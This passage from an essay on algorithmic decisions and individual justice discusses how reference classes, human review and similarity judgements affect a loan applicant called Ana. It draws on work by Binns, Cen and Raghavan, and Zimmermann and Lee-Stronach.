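- Uncertainty: the lender should consider how much it really knows about people in her position, and not treat 0.60 as a settled fact about her.

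The last two can conflict, because narrower reference classes contain fewer people. If only three earlier borrowers match Ana on everything, a different outcome for one of them would change her estimate by 33 percentage points.

Human review can't catch every exception. Cen and Raghavan list four ways that exceptions arise, and Ana's missing hospital record is an example of only one, partial observability. Exceptions can also arise because the training data contain too few people like her, the model is too simple, or conditions have changed since the lender collected the data. In those cases Ana may have no document to show the officer, and the officer may have no reason to suspect a problem.

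They also give a reason to worry more about a model's mistakes than about a person's. If many employers use the same hiring algorithm, an applicant whom it underrates may be rejected by all of them, whereas human recruiters make different mistakes. Human inconsistency is therefore a partial advantage for Ana, who can try another lender, but less of one for a defendant in Harris County, who can't try another magistrate.

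The proposal is less demanding than Binns's ideal. It allows generalisation and doesn't require a human to decide every case, so a detailed model that handled uncertainty well might satisfy it for low-stakes decisions. It also partly answers Binns's second challenge, since it directs attention to the people with the most to lose. But it is hard to decide how much care is enough. A busy lender could call almost any check "due diligence" unless a regulator or court set a standard.

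### Similar cases in an unjust society

In *Proceed with Caution* (2022), Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach defend human judgement on different grounds. They argue that procedural justice requires treating relevantly similar cases alike, and that algorithms can't do this on their own under structural injustice, where social institutions systematically disadvantage some groups, because their models of which cases are relevantly similar aren't nuanced enough.

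In Binns's example, a bank's clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines. A model trained on the bank's records could treat a man and a woman who had paid equally late as different. It could also treat a man and a woman with identical records as alike, although the man had been late more often. A human reviewer couldn't detect either mistake from the records alone, and would have to ask how the bank had produced those records.

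Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that people who use algorithms must not accept the outputs carelessly. Users should deliberate about which cases are similar, and when they are unsure whether to trust an output, they should suspend judgement and gather more information. Cen and Raghavan ask for similar care, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach are mainly concerned with comparing people properly. Their view would support reviewing the similarity metric as well as reading Ana's letter.

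The same example shows a weakness in the argument. The bank's records were misleading because clerks had used their discretion unfairly. Asking the same clerks to judge similarity case by case could repeat the injustice. Human deliberation may be necessary to notice the problem, but reviewers need some way to check their own judgments. Statistics on how they treat different groups would be one of the more useful checks.

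### Models that read letters

Binns's complaint about fixed inputs is weaker for a language model, which could read Ana's explanation of her missed payments in her own words. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such models could in theory predict behaviour from unstructured material, such as clinical reports, though this would raise new questions about whether the predictions are valid. The complaint about inference would still apply even if the model read the letter.
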